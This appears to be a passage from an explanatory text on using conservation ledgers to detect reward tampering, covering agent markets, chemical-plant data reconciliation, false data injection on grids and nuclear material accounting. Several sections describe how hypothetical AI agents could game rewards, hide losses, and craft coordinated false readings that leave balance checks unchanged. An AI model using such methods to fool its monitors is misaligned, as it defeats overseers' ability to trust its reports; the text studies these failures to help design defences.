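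To test property rights more specifically, they stopped selling the world to the highest bidder and chose the winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, as some researchers had recommended for systems like Holland's. An owner could then be forced to accept a bad offer. If it bid 9 to keep the world and the only other agent bid 3, it would have to sell for 3 a quarter of the time. With this change the machine never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

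Besides weakening property rights, the lottery led to worse choices of stacker. Hundreds of stackers, each with a different way of moving the blocks, compete at each step. The auction picks the one with the highest estimate of its own progress, while a lottery often picks a worse one. The experiment shows that the auction was essential, but not how much of the damage came from forced sales rather than poor choices.

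Other researchers have found the machine hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version with some changes, such as a fixed reward and only one rule per agent. Given five agents that together could solve any Blocks World puzzle, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. When it had to find its own agents, it typically got stuck at five blocks. Allowing the five expert agents to have children, even without mutation, slowed progress considerably, probably because the children kept winning the auctions. The rebuilt machine did learn to solve a small maze that required remembering one bit of information. Conservation and ownership make some kinds of cheating unprofitable, but they don't by themselves make a market learn reliably.

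### Later markets

According to *Stochastic Market Games* (2022), Chang and colleagues (2020) later combined the idea of trading the right to act with different reinforcement learning algorithms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, add that Chang and colleagues used Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In an ordinary auction, a bidder that values the right to act at 10 does best by bidding just above its nearest rival, so its bid doesn't show how much it values that right. In a Vickrey auction it can safely bid 10, because its own bid doesn't affect the price it pays if it wins.

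Chang and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium of this market, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior, produces the best possible policy for the whole system. Designers who use such an auction still have to check that each sale conserves money. Suppose the two highest bids are 10 and 7, and the buyer pays 7. Money is conserved if the seller receives 7, but if the seller receives the winning bid of 10, the sale creates 3 units of money.

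Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose two markets. In their "deep market", one agent owns the world at a time, as in the Hayek machine. Payments between agents balance, but every new agent receives an allowance. Unless existing agents fund these allowances, as parents do in the Hayek machine, the allowances create money, as the starting sums in Holland's scheme did. An allowance of 5 for each of 1,000 newcomers would add 5,000 units before any agent had solved a problem. The owner may also have to pay a small rent, to discourage it from holding on to the world. This rent removes money, but nothing in the design makes the amount removed match the amount added.

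In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's "wide market", agents own quantities of separate goods, such as iron ore, instead of the whole world. At each step the market sets prices, charges each agent for the goods it will hold and pays it for the goods it held before. If the market distributes exactly the goods that the agents brought to it, total charges equal total payments and money is conserved. But the money can balance even when the records of goods are wrong. If an agent's record shows 12 tonnes of ore and it has only 10, buyers pay for 2 tonnes that don't exist. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to assign ownership when agents can't observe the true state of the world. They also leave open how to express standard reinforcement learning problems in this form.

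### When the outside reward is wrong

All these schemes treat reward from outside as genuine. In Schmidhuber's network an external critic determines which behavior is useful, and in the Hayek machine payments come from the world. If an agent finds a way to trigger a payment without doing the task, the accounts record the payment as legitimate income.

Suppose the agents of a Hayek machine control the cleaning robot in Osei's gridworld, and the world pays 1 point whenever a patch of dirt disappears from the sensor's view. Each action costs 0.1 points in tax. Covering a patch takes one action and earns 0.9 points after tax, while delivering it takes at least three and earns at most 0.7. An agent that covers dirt can therefore outbid any chain of agents that delivers it, so the robot covers the dirt even though every sale is voluntary and every payment balances.

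The market would also reward agents that help with the tampering. If one agent has to fetch the rug before another can use it, the second pays the first for fetching it. The Hayek machine coordinated hundreds of agents toward a distant reward through such payments, and it would do the same for a distant opportunity to tamper. Chang and colleagues' proof doesn't prevent this, because tampering may be the best policy under a corrupted reward.

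Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the fixed reward with "consumers" that bid for the states they want. These consumers could represent different people's preferences, which would let people stop paying for a result they dislike. But people who see only the camera image would pay as much for a covered patch as for a clean one.

Conservation also needs protection from the agents. If they can edit the record of their own wealth, as Eurisko's heuristics could edit its code, they can also change the rule that payments must balance. The designers could detect invented credit, but they would need to keep a separate record of the total reward paid in and compare it with the agents' combined wealth.

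## Mass balance in process plants: finding bad readings and leaks

Credit inside a program is a number, so a correct ledger balances exactly, but ledgers of physical material rarely do because scales and meters are noisy. Chemical engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s. They use mass balances to correct small errors in their readings and to find broken meters and leaks. These methods work well against accidents, but an agent that falsifies the right combination of readings can avoid changing the residual, which is the amount by which the ledger fails to balance.

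### Correcting readings that don't add up

A splitter is a junction where one pipe divides into two. Suppose 100 kg of water enters a splitter each minute, with 60 kg leaving through the left outlet and 40 kg through the right. The three meters read 102, 60 and 39. At least one reading must be wrong, since the outlet readings add up to 99 and the inlet reading is 102, but the operators don't know which.

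Data reconciliation replaces the readings with the closest set of flows that balances. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* traces the field to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson, who stated and solved the problem for linear balance equations. The oil company Amoco had the earliest published installation, and Exxon later wrote its own software and used it widely.

*Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (Narasimhan and Bhatt, 2015) sets out the method for a plant running steadily. The true flows x satisfy Ax = 0, where the matrix A has a row for each balance and a column for each flow. An entry is 1 if the flow enters that part of the plant, −1 if it leaves and 0 if it does neither. The splitter has one balance, so A = [1 −1 −1], and Ax = 0 means x₁ − x₂ − x₃ = 0. Engineers can include a tank by treating any rise in its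 level as another outflow, which accounts for opening and closing stocks.

The readings y are the true flows plus random errors. A covariance matrix V describes the typical size of the errors and whether they tend to occur together. If the errors are independent, V has each meter's variance on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In this example, the inlet meter has a standard deviation of 2 kg and the outlet meters 1 kg each, so squaring gives variances of 4, 1 and 1.

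Reconciliation finds the x that minimizes (y − x)ᵀV⁻¹(y − x) while satisfying Ax = 0. For the splitter, the quantity to minimize is

(102 − x₁)²/4 + (60 − x₂)² + (39 − x₃)².

Dividing by the variance lets the less reliable inlet reading move further. The general solution is

x̂ = y − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ay.

The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that the best adjustment has the form VAᵀλ, where λ contains one number per balance. The adjusted readings must balance, so Ay − AVAᵀλ = 0, which gives λ = (AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ay.

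In the example, Ay = 102 − 60 − 39 = 3 and AVAᵀ = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so λ = 0.5. Each reading moves by 0.5 times its variance, so the inlet falls by 2 and each outlet rises by 0.5. The reconciled flows are 100, 60.5 and 39.5, which balance. They are closer to the true flows overall, although the left outlet's estimate is slightly worse.

The improvement is larger in bigger networks. Narasimhan and Bhatt simulated 1,000 sets of readings from a plant with six flows and four balances. Reconciliation reduced the typical error in every flow, by 28% at the inlet and 61% for the flow with the noisiest meter.

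### Testing for a large error

Suppose the right-hand meter is faulty and reads 29 instead of 39. Engineers call this a gross error, a reading that is wrong by more than ordinary noise. The same formula turns readings of 102, 60 and 29 into flows of 93.3, 62.2 and 31.2. These balance, but all three are wrong, and the largest adjustment falls on the inlet meter, which was working. Stanley (1982), in *Online Data Reconciliation for Process Control*, warns that a gross error gets "smeared" over all the estimates in this way, so the size of an adjustment doesn't show which meter is at fault.

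Engineers therefore test the readings before they rely on the reconciled flows. The residual is r = Ay. If the meters have only random errors, r averages zero and has covariance AVAᵀ, so the statistic

rᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹r

measures how large the residual is compared with ordinary noise. For normally distributed errors it follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per independent balance. With a single balance, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. The original readings give 3²/6 = 1.5, which passes. The readings with the faulty meter give 13²/6 = 28.2, which fails by a wide margin.

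The cutoff also determines how much can go missing without an alarm. The splitter's test raises an alarm when the residual is larger than √(3.84 × 6) = 4.8 kg in either direction. It will catch a loss of 10 kg a minute about 98% of the time, but a loss of 3 kg only about 23% of the time. Replacing the inlet meter with one as good as the outlet meters would raise the chance of catching the 3 kg loss to about 41%. In a simulated plant with 61 streams, Mah, Stanley and Downing (1976) found that their test appeared effective for errors of 20% or more. An agent that hides a little at a time can escape detection unless someone repeats the test and adds up the results, as nuclear inspectors do.

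Reconciliation alone does not remove the incentive to falsify a reading. Suppose an agent earns points for each kilogram that leaves through the left outlet, and the readings happen to balance exactly. If the agent adds 3 kg to the left meter's reading, the residual becomes −3 and the statistic is 1.5, too small to raise an alarm. The reconciled flow through the left outlet rises by 2.5 kg, so the agent earns points for five-sixths of what it added.

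### Locating the fault

Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, review a test that divides each meter's adjustment by the standard deviation of that adjustment. The meter with the highest score is the first to suspect. But they show that every meter gets the same score when the only constraint is a total mass balance. On the splitter, all three meters score 13/√6 = 5.3.

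To locate the fault, engineers need more balances. Suppose they install a backup meter further along the right outlet pipe, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and it reads 40. The right and backup meters measure the same flow, so their readings should match, which gives a second balance. Engineers can now remove one meter at a time and check whether the other three agree:

| Meter removed | Remaining check | Residual | Statistic |
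|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet | right − backup | −11 | 60.5 |
| Left | right − backup | −11 | 60.5 |
| Right | inlet − left − backup | 2 | 0.7 |
| Backup | inlet − left − right | 13 | 28.2 |

Only removing the meter with the bad reading brings the statistic below 3.84. The remaining meters give an estimate of 40.3 kg for its flow, close to the true 40 kg.

This works because the right meter is redundant, meaning that engineers can remove it and still calculate the flow it measures. Not every meter in a plant is redundant. Narasimhan and Bhatt simulated a plant with a recycle loop, which sends some of the material back to the start. When they kept only the meters on the inlet, the outlet and the loop, they could check the inlet and outlet readings against each other but had nothing to check the loop's reading against, so reconciliation left it unchanged. An agent could set a meter like that to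 any value without changing the residual.

Engineers can also get balances from the composition of each stream, without new flow meters. Tamhane and Mah give an example with two inlets, two outlets and three chemicals in known proportions. The total mass balance shows no problem, since all four meters score 0.625. Separate balances for the three chemicals give a combined statistic of 8.46, above the cutoff of 7.81, and two meters stand out with scores of 2.7 and 2.6. One is on an inlet and the other on an outlet, and both seem to read too high, so their errors nearly cancel in the total. The sorting robot's designers could use the same method to find waste in the wrong bin. However, the example assumes that the proportions are known exactly, and an agent that can change a stream's contents or the reported analysis would undermine that assumption.

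Removing meters until the rest agree can also identify the wrong ones as faulty. In the same example, the pair whose removal gives the best fit includes a meter that showed no sign of a fault when tested individually. Tamhane and Mah leave the final decision to the process engineer, who may know something the equations don't include.

Another of their examples shows how such knowledge can help. In a plant that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, the reaction consumes the two gases in known proportions, which engineers include in the balances. The readings fail the test with a statistic of 15.78, and the hydrogen meters on the incoming feed and the unreacted gas have the same score. Removing either meter lowers the statistic to 0.29. But if the unreacted-gas meter were faulty, the reconciled hydrogen flow in five streams would be negative, which is impossible, so the feed meter is probably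 the faulty one. It reads 89 moles a second, while the other readings imply about 98.

### Telling a leak from a bad meter

A leak can produce the same readings as a faulty meter. Suppose the meter on the right outlet works, but 10 kg of water a minute leaks out of the splitter before reaching it. The true flow through that outlet is now 30 kg a minute, and with the same small error as before, the meter reads 29. The readings are again 102, 60 and 29, and the residual is again 13.

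The backup meter also helps distinguish a faulty right meter from a leaking splitter. The backup still reads about 40 if the right meter is faulty, but if the splitter leaks, both meters read about 30.

But the readings would look the same if the inlet meter read 10 kg too high and nothing had leaked. A leak changes only the balance of the unit where it occurs. A false reading on a pipe between two units changes both of their balances, so engineers can tell it from a leak, but a false reading on a pipe from outside the plant changes only one balance, as a leak does. Engineers would need a second meter on each of the three pipes to distinguish a leak at the splitter from any single bad meter. Tamhane and Mah describe a procedure that attributes an imbalance to a leak or buildup of material only if no meter error can explain it, and even then the balance equation may be wrong.

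The distinction matters for a reward because the waste that the sorting robot hides under the machine counts as a leak. Designers who penalize the robot for every large residual will sometimes punish it for a broken scale, but if they respond to every residual by repairing the scales, the robot can keep hiding waste.

### False readings that balance

These tests depend on errors that disturb the balance. Suppose an agent adds a set of false amounts, a, to the readings. The new residual is

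A(y + a) = Ay + Aa = r + Aa.

If Aa = 0, the false amounts satisfy the balance and don't change the residual. The reconciliation formula then adds exactly a to the estimates, so the agent gets the full benefit of its false readings. More precise meters don't help, because the false amounts leave the residual unchanged no matter how small the ordinary errors are.

On the splitter, the agent can do this by adding 10 kg to both the inlet and the left meter. If it has a leak to hide, it needs to falsify only one meter:

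| What happens | Inlet | Left | Right | Residual | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 102 | 60 | 39 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right meter reads 10 kg low | 102 | 60 | 29 | 13 | 28.2 |
| 10 kg leaks | 102 | 60 | 29 | 13 | 28.2 |
| Agent adds 10 kg to the inlet and left meters | 112 | 70 | 39 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 kg leaks and agent adds 10 kg to the right meter | 102 | 60 | 39 | 3 | 1.5 |

In the fourth row, the reconciled flow through the left outlet is 70.5 kg instead of 60.5 kg. An agent rewarded for that flow would gain 10 points without moving any more water. In the last row, the readings are identical to those of a splitter that works properly, so no calculation on those three numbers could reveal the leak. The sorting robot creates the same problem when it hides 10 kg of waste and presses on the bin scale.

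Even when several false readings make the test fail, untampered meters can get the highest error scores. Suppose the agent controls the right and backup meters and adds 10 kg to each. The inlet, left, right and backup meters then read 102, 60, 49 and 50 kg. The test fails, but the untampered inlet and left meters each score 3.2, while the right and backup meters score only 0.2 and 1.6. If software automatically discarded the reading with the highest score, it would remove an untampered one, and the remaining readings would agree.

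*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011; first published in 2009) proves the corresponding result for power grids. Grid operators estimate the grid's state, a set of unknowns s, from meter readings. In a simplified linear model, the meters should read Hs, where the matrix H depends on how the grid is connected. The operators find the s that best fits the readings and raise an alarm if the readings still differ too much from Hs. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the difference doesn't change.

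The splitter fits the same formula. Its unknowns are the two outlet flows, and the inlet should read their sum, so Hc = (c₁ + c₂, c₁, c₂). Setting c to (10, 0) gives (10, 10, 0), the false amounts in the fourth row of the table.

This attack is hard to carry out on a real grid. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker needs up-to-date knowledge of how the grid is connected and access to meters that are often in protected places. The linear model is also only an approximation, and experienced operators might notice something odd. An AI agent in training may face fewer obstacles. If its reward falls whenever the residual is large, it can learn by trial and error which combinations of false readings avoid the penalty, without knowing the equations.

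### Protecting enough meters

The natural remedy is to protect some of the meters from the attacker. Liu and colleagues prove that, with m meters and n unknowns, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find false readings that leave the residual unchanged. A defender therefore has to protect at least n meters. The splitter has three meters and two unknowns, so an attacker who controls any two can falsify the flows undetected. If the defender protects two, any change to the third changes the residual.

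Which meters are protected matters as well as how many. With the backup meter installed, the splitter has four meters but still only two unknowns. Protecting the inlet and right meters would be enough, because their readings determine both outlet flows. Protecting the right and backup meters would not be enough, because both measure the same flow and the agent could still add 10 kg to the inlet and left readings. In general, protecting a set of meters is enough if every unknown can be calculated from their readings alone.

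This result assumes that the equations describe every flow, and a leak breaks that assumption. Suppose the designers protect the inlet and left meters, and the agent can falsify only the right one. If the splitter is intact, the agent can't misreport the flows without detection. But if it lets 10 kg leak, it can hide the loss by adding 10 kg to the right meter, as in the last row of the table. The leak is a third unknown, so the designers need a third protected meter. With a protected meter on every pipe, the residual is an estimate of the leak, and the agent can't alter it by falsifying readings.

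The designers must therefore protect the intake, bin and belt scales if they want to catch the sorting robot hiding waste. If they protected only two, the robot could hide waste and alter the third scale's reading to cover it up. Even with all three protected, waste hidden before it reached the intake scale would never be counted.

### Forcing a balance on biased data

Reconciliation also relies on measurement errors averaging out to zero. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) notes that all industrial measurements also contain systematic errors, which bias the reconciled values. Hydrologists have tested what happens when a model has to balance data with such errors.

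Hydrological models predict a river's flow from the rain that falls on the land draining into it. Suppose that land receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 400 mm reaches the river and 600 mm evaporates, but the records show 1,100 mm of rain. A neural network that doesn't have to conserve water can learn to discount the rainfall figure, while one that does must put the extra 100 mm somewhere, such as the river, the soil or the air. The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that this flexibility might be why ordinary neural networks predict rivers better than traditional models, which usually enforce a water balance.

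*On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on 530 river basins in the United States, using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. It compared an ordinary neural network, a similar network that strictly conserves water, and a traditional model called SAC-SMA. It concluded that Daymet probably overstates rainfall, particularly in the east. In the table, efficiency measures how well each model predicted daily flow in the median basin. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow. Shared information measures how much the predictions reveal about the actual flows across all the basins.

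| Measure | Rainfall data | Ordinary network | Strict balance | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Efficiency | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Shared information | Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Shared information | NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that imposing conservation generally harms predictions but explains only a small part of the gap between neural networks and traditional models. The harm is small and depends on the data. With the Daymet data, the ordinary network did better on a related measure of accuracy in 323 basins and the strict one in 208, though the strict network was slightly more accurate about total flow over the whole test period. With NLDAS, the strict network did better on the same measure in 282 basins and the ordinary one in 249. So a strict balance can make predictions worse when the rainfall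 data are biased, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually makes them much worse.

One reason the harm is small may be that the strict network can send water to a "trash cell", which stands for losses such as evaporation and seepage that nobody measures well across a whole basin. If the rainfall data are too high, the network can discard the excess there. It has no corresponding source, so it can't make up for rain that the records missed or water that enters from a spring.

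Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, compared a network that strictly conserves mass with a relaxed one that can also add water. In a snowy Colorado basin, the relaxed network had an efficiency of 0.81 at the outlet and 0.86 at an upstream gauge, against 0.76 and 0.77 for the strict one. But relaxing the balance doesn't always help. Among simpler networks trained on that basin alone, the strict version scored 0.68 and the relaxed one 0.57.

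Both of the more detailed networks predicted the river fairly well but got the snow wrong. They removed water from the account in winter instead of storing it as snow until spring. Part of the reason may be that each prediction started with empty storage. The strict network received only the previous 60 days of weather, so by June its account no longer included January's snow. The relaxed network received 180 days, so it is hard to tell how much of its advantage came from relaxing the balance rather than from the longer weather record.

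An unmeasured sink like the trash cell makes a balance much easier to satisfy. If the sorting robot could attribute any amount of missing waste to evaporation, its accounts would always balance. Leaving quantities out of the accounts has a similar effect. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether river models obey conservation laws, includes 26 tests that one flood-forecasting network can't fail because they need quantities it doesn't report. The network reports only runoff, and it failed six of the 11 tests that need nothing else. In one of them, switching from daily to hourly records of the same weather changed the predicted runoff by an amount equal to 73.8% of the rainfall.

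Biased data can also turn a penalty on the residual into an incentive to tamper. Suppose the sorting robot's intake scale reads 5% high, and its three scales are otherwise as precise as the splitter's meters. If 100 kg arrives and the robot accounts for all of it, the average residual is 5 kg, which gives a statistic of 25/6 = 4.2 and raises an alarm. The robot can avoid the penalty by adding 5 kg to the bin scale's reading. Designers have to find and correct such biases before they penalize the residual, or training may teach a robot that reports accurately to falsify its readings.

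## Nuclear material accounting: balances against a deliberate thief

Plant engineers mostly look for meters that have failed by accident, but nuclear inspectors have to allow for plant operators who steal material and falsify the records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has used mass balances against this threat for more than 50 years. The balances can expose a large or sudden theft, but at a big plant, ordinary measurement error can hide a slow theft of enough plutonium for several bombs.

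### Material unaccounted for

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, which other plants make into new fuel. As Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) explain in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, inspectors want to detect the removal of even one bomb's worth of plutonium before anyone can build the bomb. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity and sets it at 8 kg. In its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA estimates that making bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and one to three weeks from plutonium oxide. Inspectors therefore aim to detect a sudden theft within a month.

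To look for losses, the plant's operator balances the accounts, usually once a year, and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

This is the residual of the balance equation for plutonium, with waste and radioactive decay included among the shipments.

For countable items such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other value. Powders and liquids rarely balance exactly, because some plutonium sticks to the equipment, some ends up in waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. A MUF of 10 kg could come from theft, plutonium left in the pipes or measurement error, and inspectors can't rule out theft until someone finds the cause.

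### Why a 1% error matters

The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, measures how far MUF typically is from zero when nothing is missing. The IAEA expects σ to be about 1% of the plutonium that passes through a reprocessing plant. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they should raise an alarm when MUF exceeds 1.645σ, which is 132 kg. A theft of exactly 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger:

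3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg.

That is almost 33 significant quantities. A theft of 8 kg would trigger the alarm 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is stolen.

Marvin Miller of MIT published a similar estimate in 1990 for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. He put the detectable loss at 246 kg, according to Lyman (2005) in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The same formula gives this figure for a plant that handles about 7,500 kg a year.

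Tolerating more false alarms wouldn't help much. Even if inspectors accepted one every five years, the detectable loss would be 199 kg. Lyman argues that the public would accept more false alarms for the sake of security, as it does at airports. But Kuperman and colleagues, who include Lyman, warn that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. The IAEA's glossary lists 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, and at that rate the detectable loss would rise to 318 kg.

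Better instruments would reduce the detectable loss in proportion to σ. An uncertainty of 0.3% would lower it to 79 kg, but reaching 8 kg with one balance a year would take an uncertainty of 0.03%. Lyman infers from the IAEA's expected uncertainty, which was still 1% in 2001, that measurement had barely improved since Miller's estimate. The figure is still 1% in the 2022 glossary, but this is weak evidence about the instruments because the IAEA set these values in the 1970s as a standard that plants should be able to meet. Some plants may now do better.

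### Weekly balances and patient thieves

Another way to reduce the error is to balance the accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. Miller calculated that weekly balances could detect the sudden theft of 8 kg. If the plant operates for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg a week, and a 1% error is 1.6 kg. Testing 50 times a year gives more chances for a false alarm, so inspectors have to raise each week's threshold to 3.08σ to keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%. They would still detect the theft of 8 kg in a single week 97% of the time.

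A patient thief could instead take 160 grams a week for 50 weeks. Each theft is a tenth of the weekly standard deviation, so the weekly tests would almost never detect it. To look for slow losses, the IAEA also adds up MUF over several periods and calls the total cumulative MUF. If each week's error is independent of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the 50-week total is 1.6 × √50 ≈ 11.3 kg.

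The table shows the chance of detecting different thefts from the 8,000 kg plant. Each method gives a false alarm in 5% of years.

| Method | 8 kg in one week | 8 kg over a year | 40 kg over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yearly balance, σ = 80 kg | 6% | 6% | 13% |
| Weekly balances, tested separately | 97% | 7% | 22% |
| Total of weekly balances, independent errors | 17% | 17% | 97% |

The weekly balances together cover the same flows as the yearly balance. Their total has a much smaller standard deviation only because the table assumes different errors. The 80 kg standard deviation is right if the same error affects every measurement all year, as with a badly calibrated scale. The 11.3 kg figure is right if each week's error is independent of the others. Real plants have both kinds of error, and the IAEA notes that repeating a measurement reduces only the second.

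*Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (1993) models the problem as a game between an inspector and an operator who chooses how much to take in each period. In one version, the time of detection doesn't matter and the operator commits to a plan at the start. For the plant above, with independent errors, the operator's best plan in this version is to take the same amount every week. The yearly total is the most powerful test against that plan, so no test can guarantee more than a 17% chance of catching an 8 kg theft. That total is available only at the end of the year, when the operator may have had most of the plutonium for months.

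Inspectors can also watch for changes over time. A badly calibrated scale adds roughly the same amount to MUF each week, so a theft that begins in June should make MUF grow faster from June onward. This method doesn't work if the theft began on the plant's first day, because inspectors have no theft-free period to compare against. The same would be true of a sorting robot that had hidden a little waste every day since its designers first switched it on.

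Weekly balances are also hard to carry out. Lyman reports that emptying the equipment, measuring everything and resolving the anomalies takes about a week at a large plant. Operators would instead have to estimate the plutonium inside running equipment. If the opening and closing estimates each had an error of 5 kg, the weekly standard deviation would rise from 1.6 kg to 7.2 kg, and the smallest sudden theft that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 34 kg. These errors matter less for detecting slow theft, because they cancel in the cumulative total. Each closing inventory is also the next week's opening inventory, so an error in it raises one week's MUF and lowers the next by the same amount. The intermediate terms of a potential-based reward cancel in the same way.

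Inspectors supplement the balances with seals and cameras. A seal on a plutonium tank can reveal an unauthorized withdrawal far too small to show up in MUF, and cameras can record fuel as it leaves the storage pool. But Kuperman and colleagues write that seals and cameras can't cover much of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves and pumps. Automation can add to the difficulty. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (1990) noted that remote handling protects workers from radiation but may leave inspectors with less access to the material.

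### Falsified records

So far the thief has kept accurate records and relied on measurement error to hide the loss, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". The thief can also leave the stolen plutonium in the records by declaring empty containers full. This false entry satisfies the balance equation, as the coordinated meter readings do in a process plant, so MUF stays the same.

Inspectors can detect this only by taking measurements of their own. The IAEA calls the method "diversion into D", after the statistic that compares the operator's figures with the inspectors'. Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose containers at random. If a store has N containers and the thief has tampered with d of them, the number that inspectors need to check is approximately

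n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

where β is the chance that they pick only untouched containers.

Consider a store of 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The table shows how many containers inspectors must measure for at least a 90% chance of including one that the thief has tampered with:

| How the thief takes 8 kg | Shortfall in each affected container | Containers to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Empties 4 containers | 100% | 44 |
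| Takes a tenth from 40 containers | 10% | 6 |
| Takes a little from all 100 | 4% | 1 |

The thief can't make the affected containers both rare and hard to recognize. If the thief empties a few, inspectors may not pick one, but they will easily recognize any they do pick. If the thief takes a little from every container, inspectors are certain to pick an affected one, but they need an instrument that can detect a 4% shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among methods of different precision, some to catch empty containers and some to catch small shortfalls.

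The operator must not know in advance which containers the inspectors will choose, or the thief could leave those alone. The operators of two plants also shouldn't know that their inspections will fall on different days, because one could lend plutonium to the other and inspectors would count it twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects both plants at once to prevent this. At fuel fabrication plants, it can also make random visits at short notice while the operator submits data in near real time, so the operator has to commit to figures before learning when anyone will check them.

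Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Accountancy Verification*, ask whether inspectors should use the operator's figures, since inspections exist because those figures may be false. Inspectors measure only a sample, so they need the declared totals to work out what it implies for the rest. The IAEA calculates its own estimate of MUF by scaling up its samples where it has them and using the operator's figures where it doesn't. A false entry for a group of containers that nobody sampled would therefore carry over into the inspectors' estimate.

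The inspectors' measurements must also be independent. At Rokkasho, according to Lyman, the IAEA agreed to share an on-site laboratory with the operator instead of having its own, which creates an opportunity for tampering. The designers of the safeguards there credited their success mainly to open cooperation among the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Neither a thief nor an AI agent whose reward depended on the inspectors' results would cooperate in this way.

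### The leak at THORP

In 2005 a material balance helped reveal a large loss at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. The cause was a leak rather than theft. A pipe that carried dissolved fuel to a measuring tank had cracked, and the liquid had collected on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. In a safety bulletin, the US Department of Energy dates the start of the leak to possibly July 2004 and the main break to about 15 January 2005.

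About 83,000 liters had escaped by the time anyone noticed. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* says it contained 160 kg of plutonium, and Lyman says 190 kg. Either figure is at least 20 significant quantities.

The fuel at THORP leaked before it reached the tank where the plant first measured its plutonium, so the plant's measurements missed the loss, much as waste hidden before the sorting robot's intake scale never enters the robot's accounts. But the power stations had estimated how much plutonium they sent. The plant's safeguards department compared those estimates with the plant's measurements and found an unusual difference in March 2005. On 19 April, staff put a camera into the cell and saw the liquid, as Process Engineering's *'Complacency' exacerbated Thorp leak* (2005) reports.

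Lyman credits the accountants with the first indication of a problem at a plant where several of the safety indicators were not working. This is good evidence that a balance can catch what direct sensors miss, but also that it can do so slowly. The leak was discovered at least eight months after it began, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

Part of the delay came from how people responded. More than a month passed between the first clear signals and the plant's shutdown, according to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the company's inquiry. In a report quoted by Bellona, Britain's Health and Safety Executive blamed a culture that tolerated ignoring alarms and an "absence of a questioning attitude", even when the accounting data suggested a problem.

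The plant's operator had also overstated what its accounts could do. In 2001 its staff and European inspectors described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the company wrote that the system provided overall balances and wasn't meant to track material that quickly. It recommended a new system to detect leaks promptly. Lyman, a longtime critic of plutonium safeguards, found no sign that the European inspectors had noticed the leak sooner than the operator, although they had access to the plant's data.

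Checking the pipes directly remains difficult. In March 2026 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspected THORP and was satisfied with its controls on leaks, but not with its examination and maintenance. According to ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 54111* (2026), a drone had examined the inside of only the first 15 meters of a 500-meter pipe bridge.

### The discrepancies at Tokai

THORP's balance indicated a loss that a camera could confirm. Two plants at Tokai in Japan reported large discrepancies that took years to explain.

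The first plant, which made plutonium fuel, opened in 1988, and its operator soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the powder in place, but Lyman gives its overall uncertainty as about 15%. That is about 10 kg out of 69 kg, so even if the measured powder matched the whole discrepancy, the measurement couldn't rule out the theft of 8 kg.

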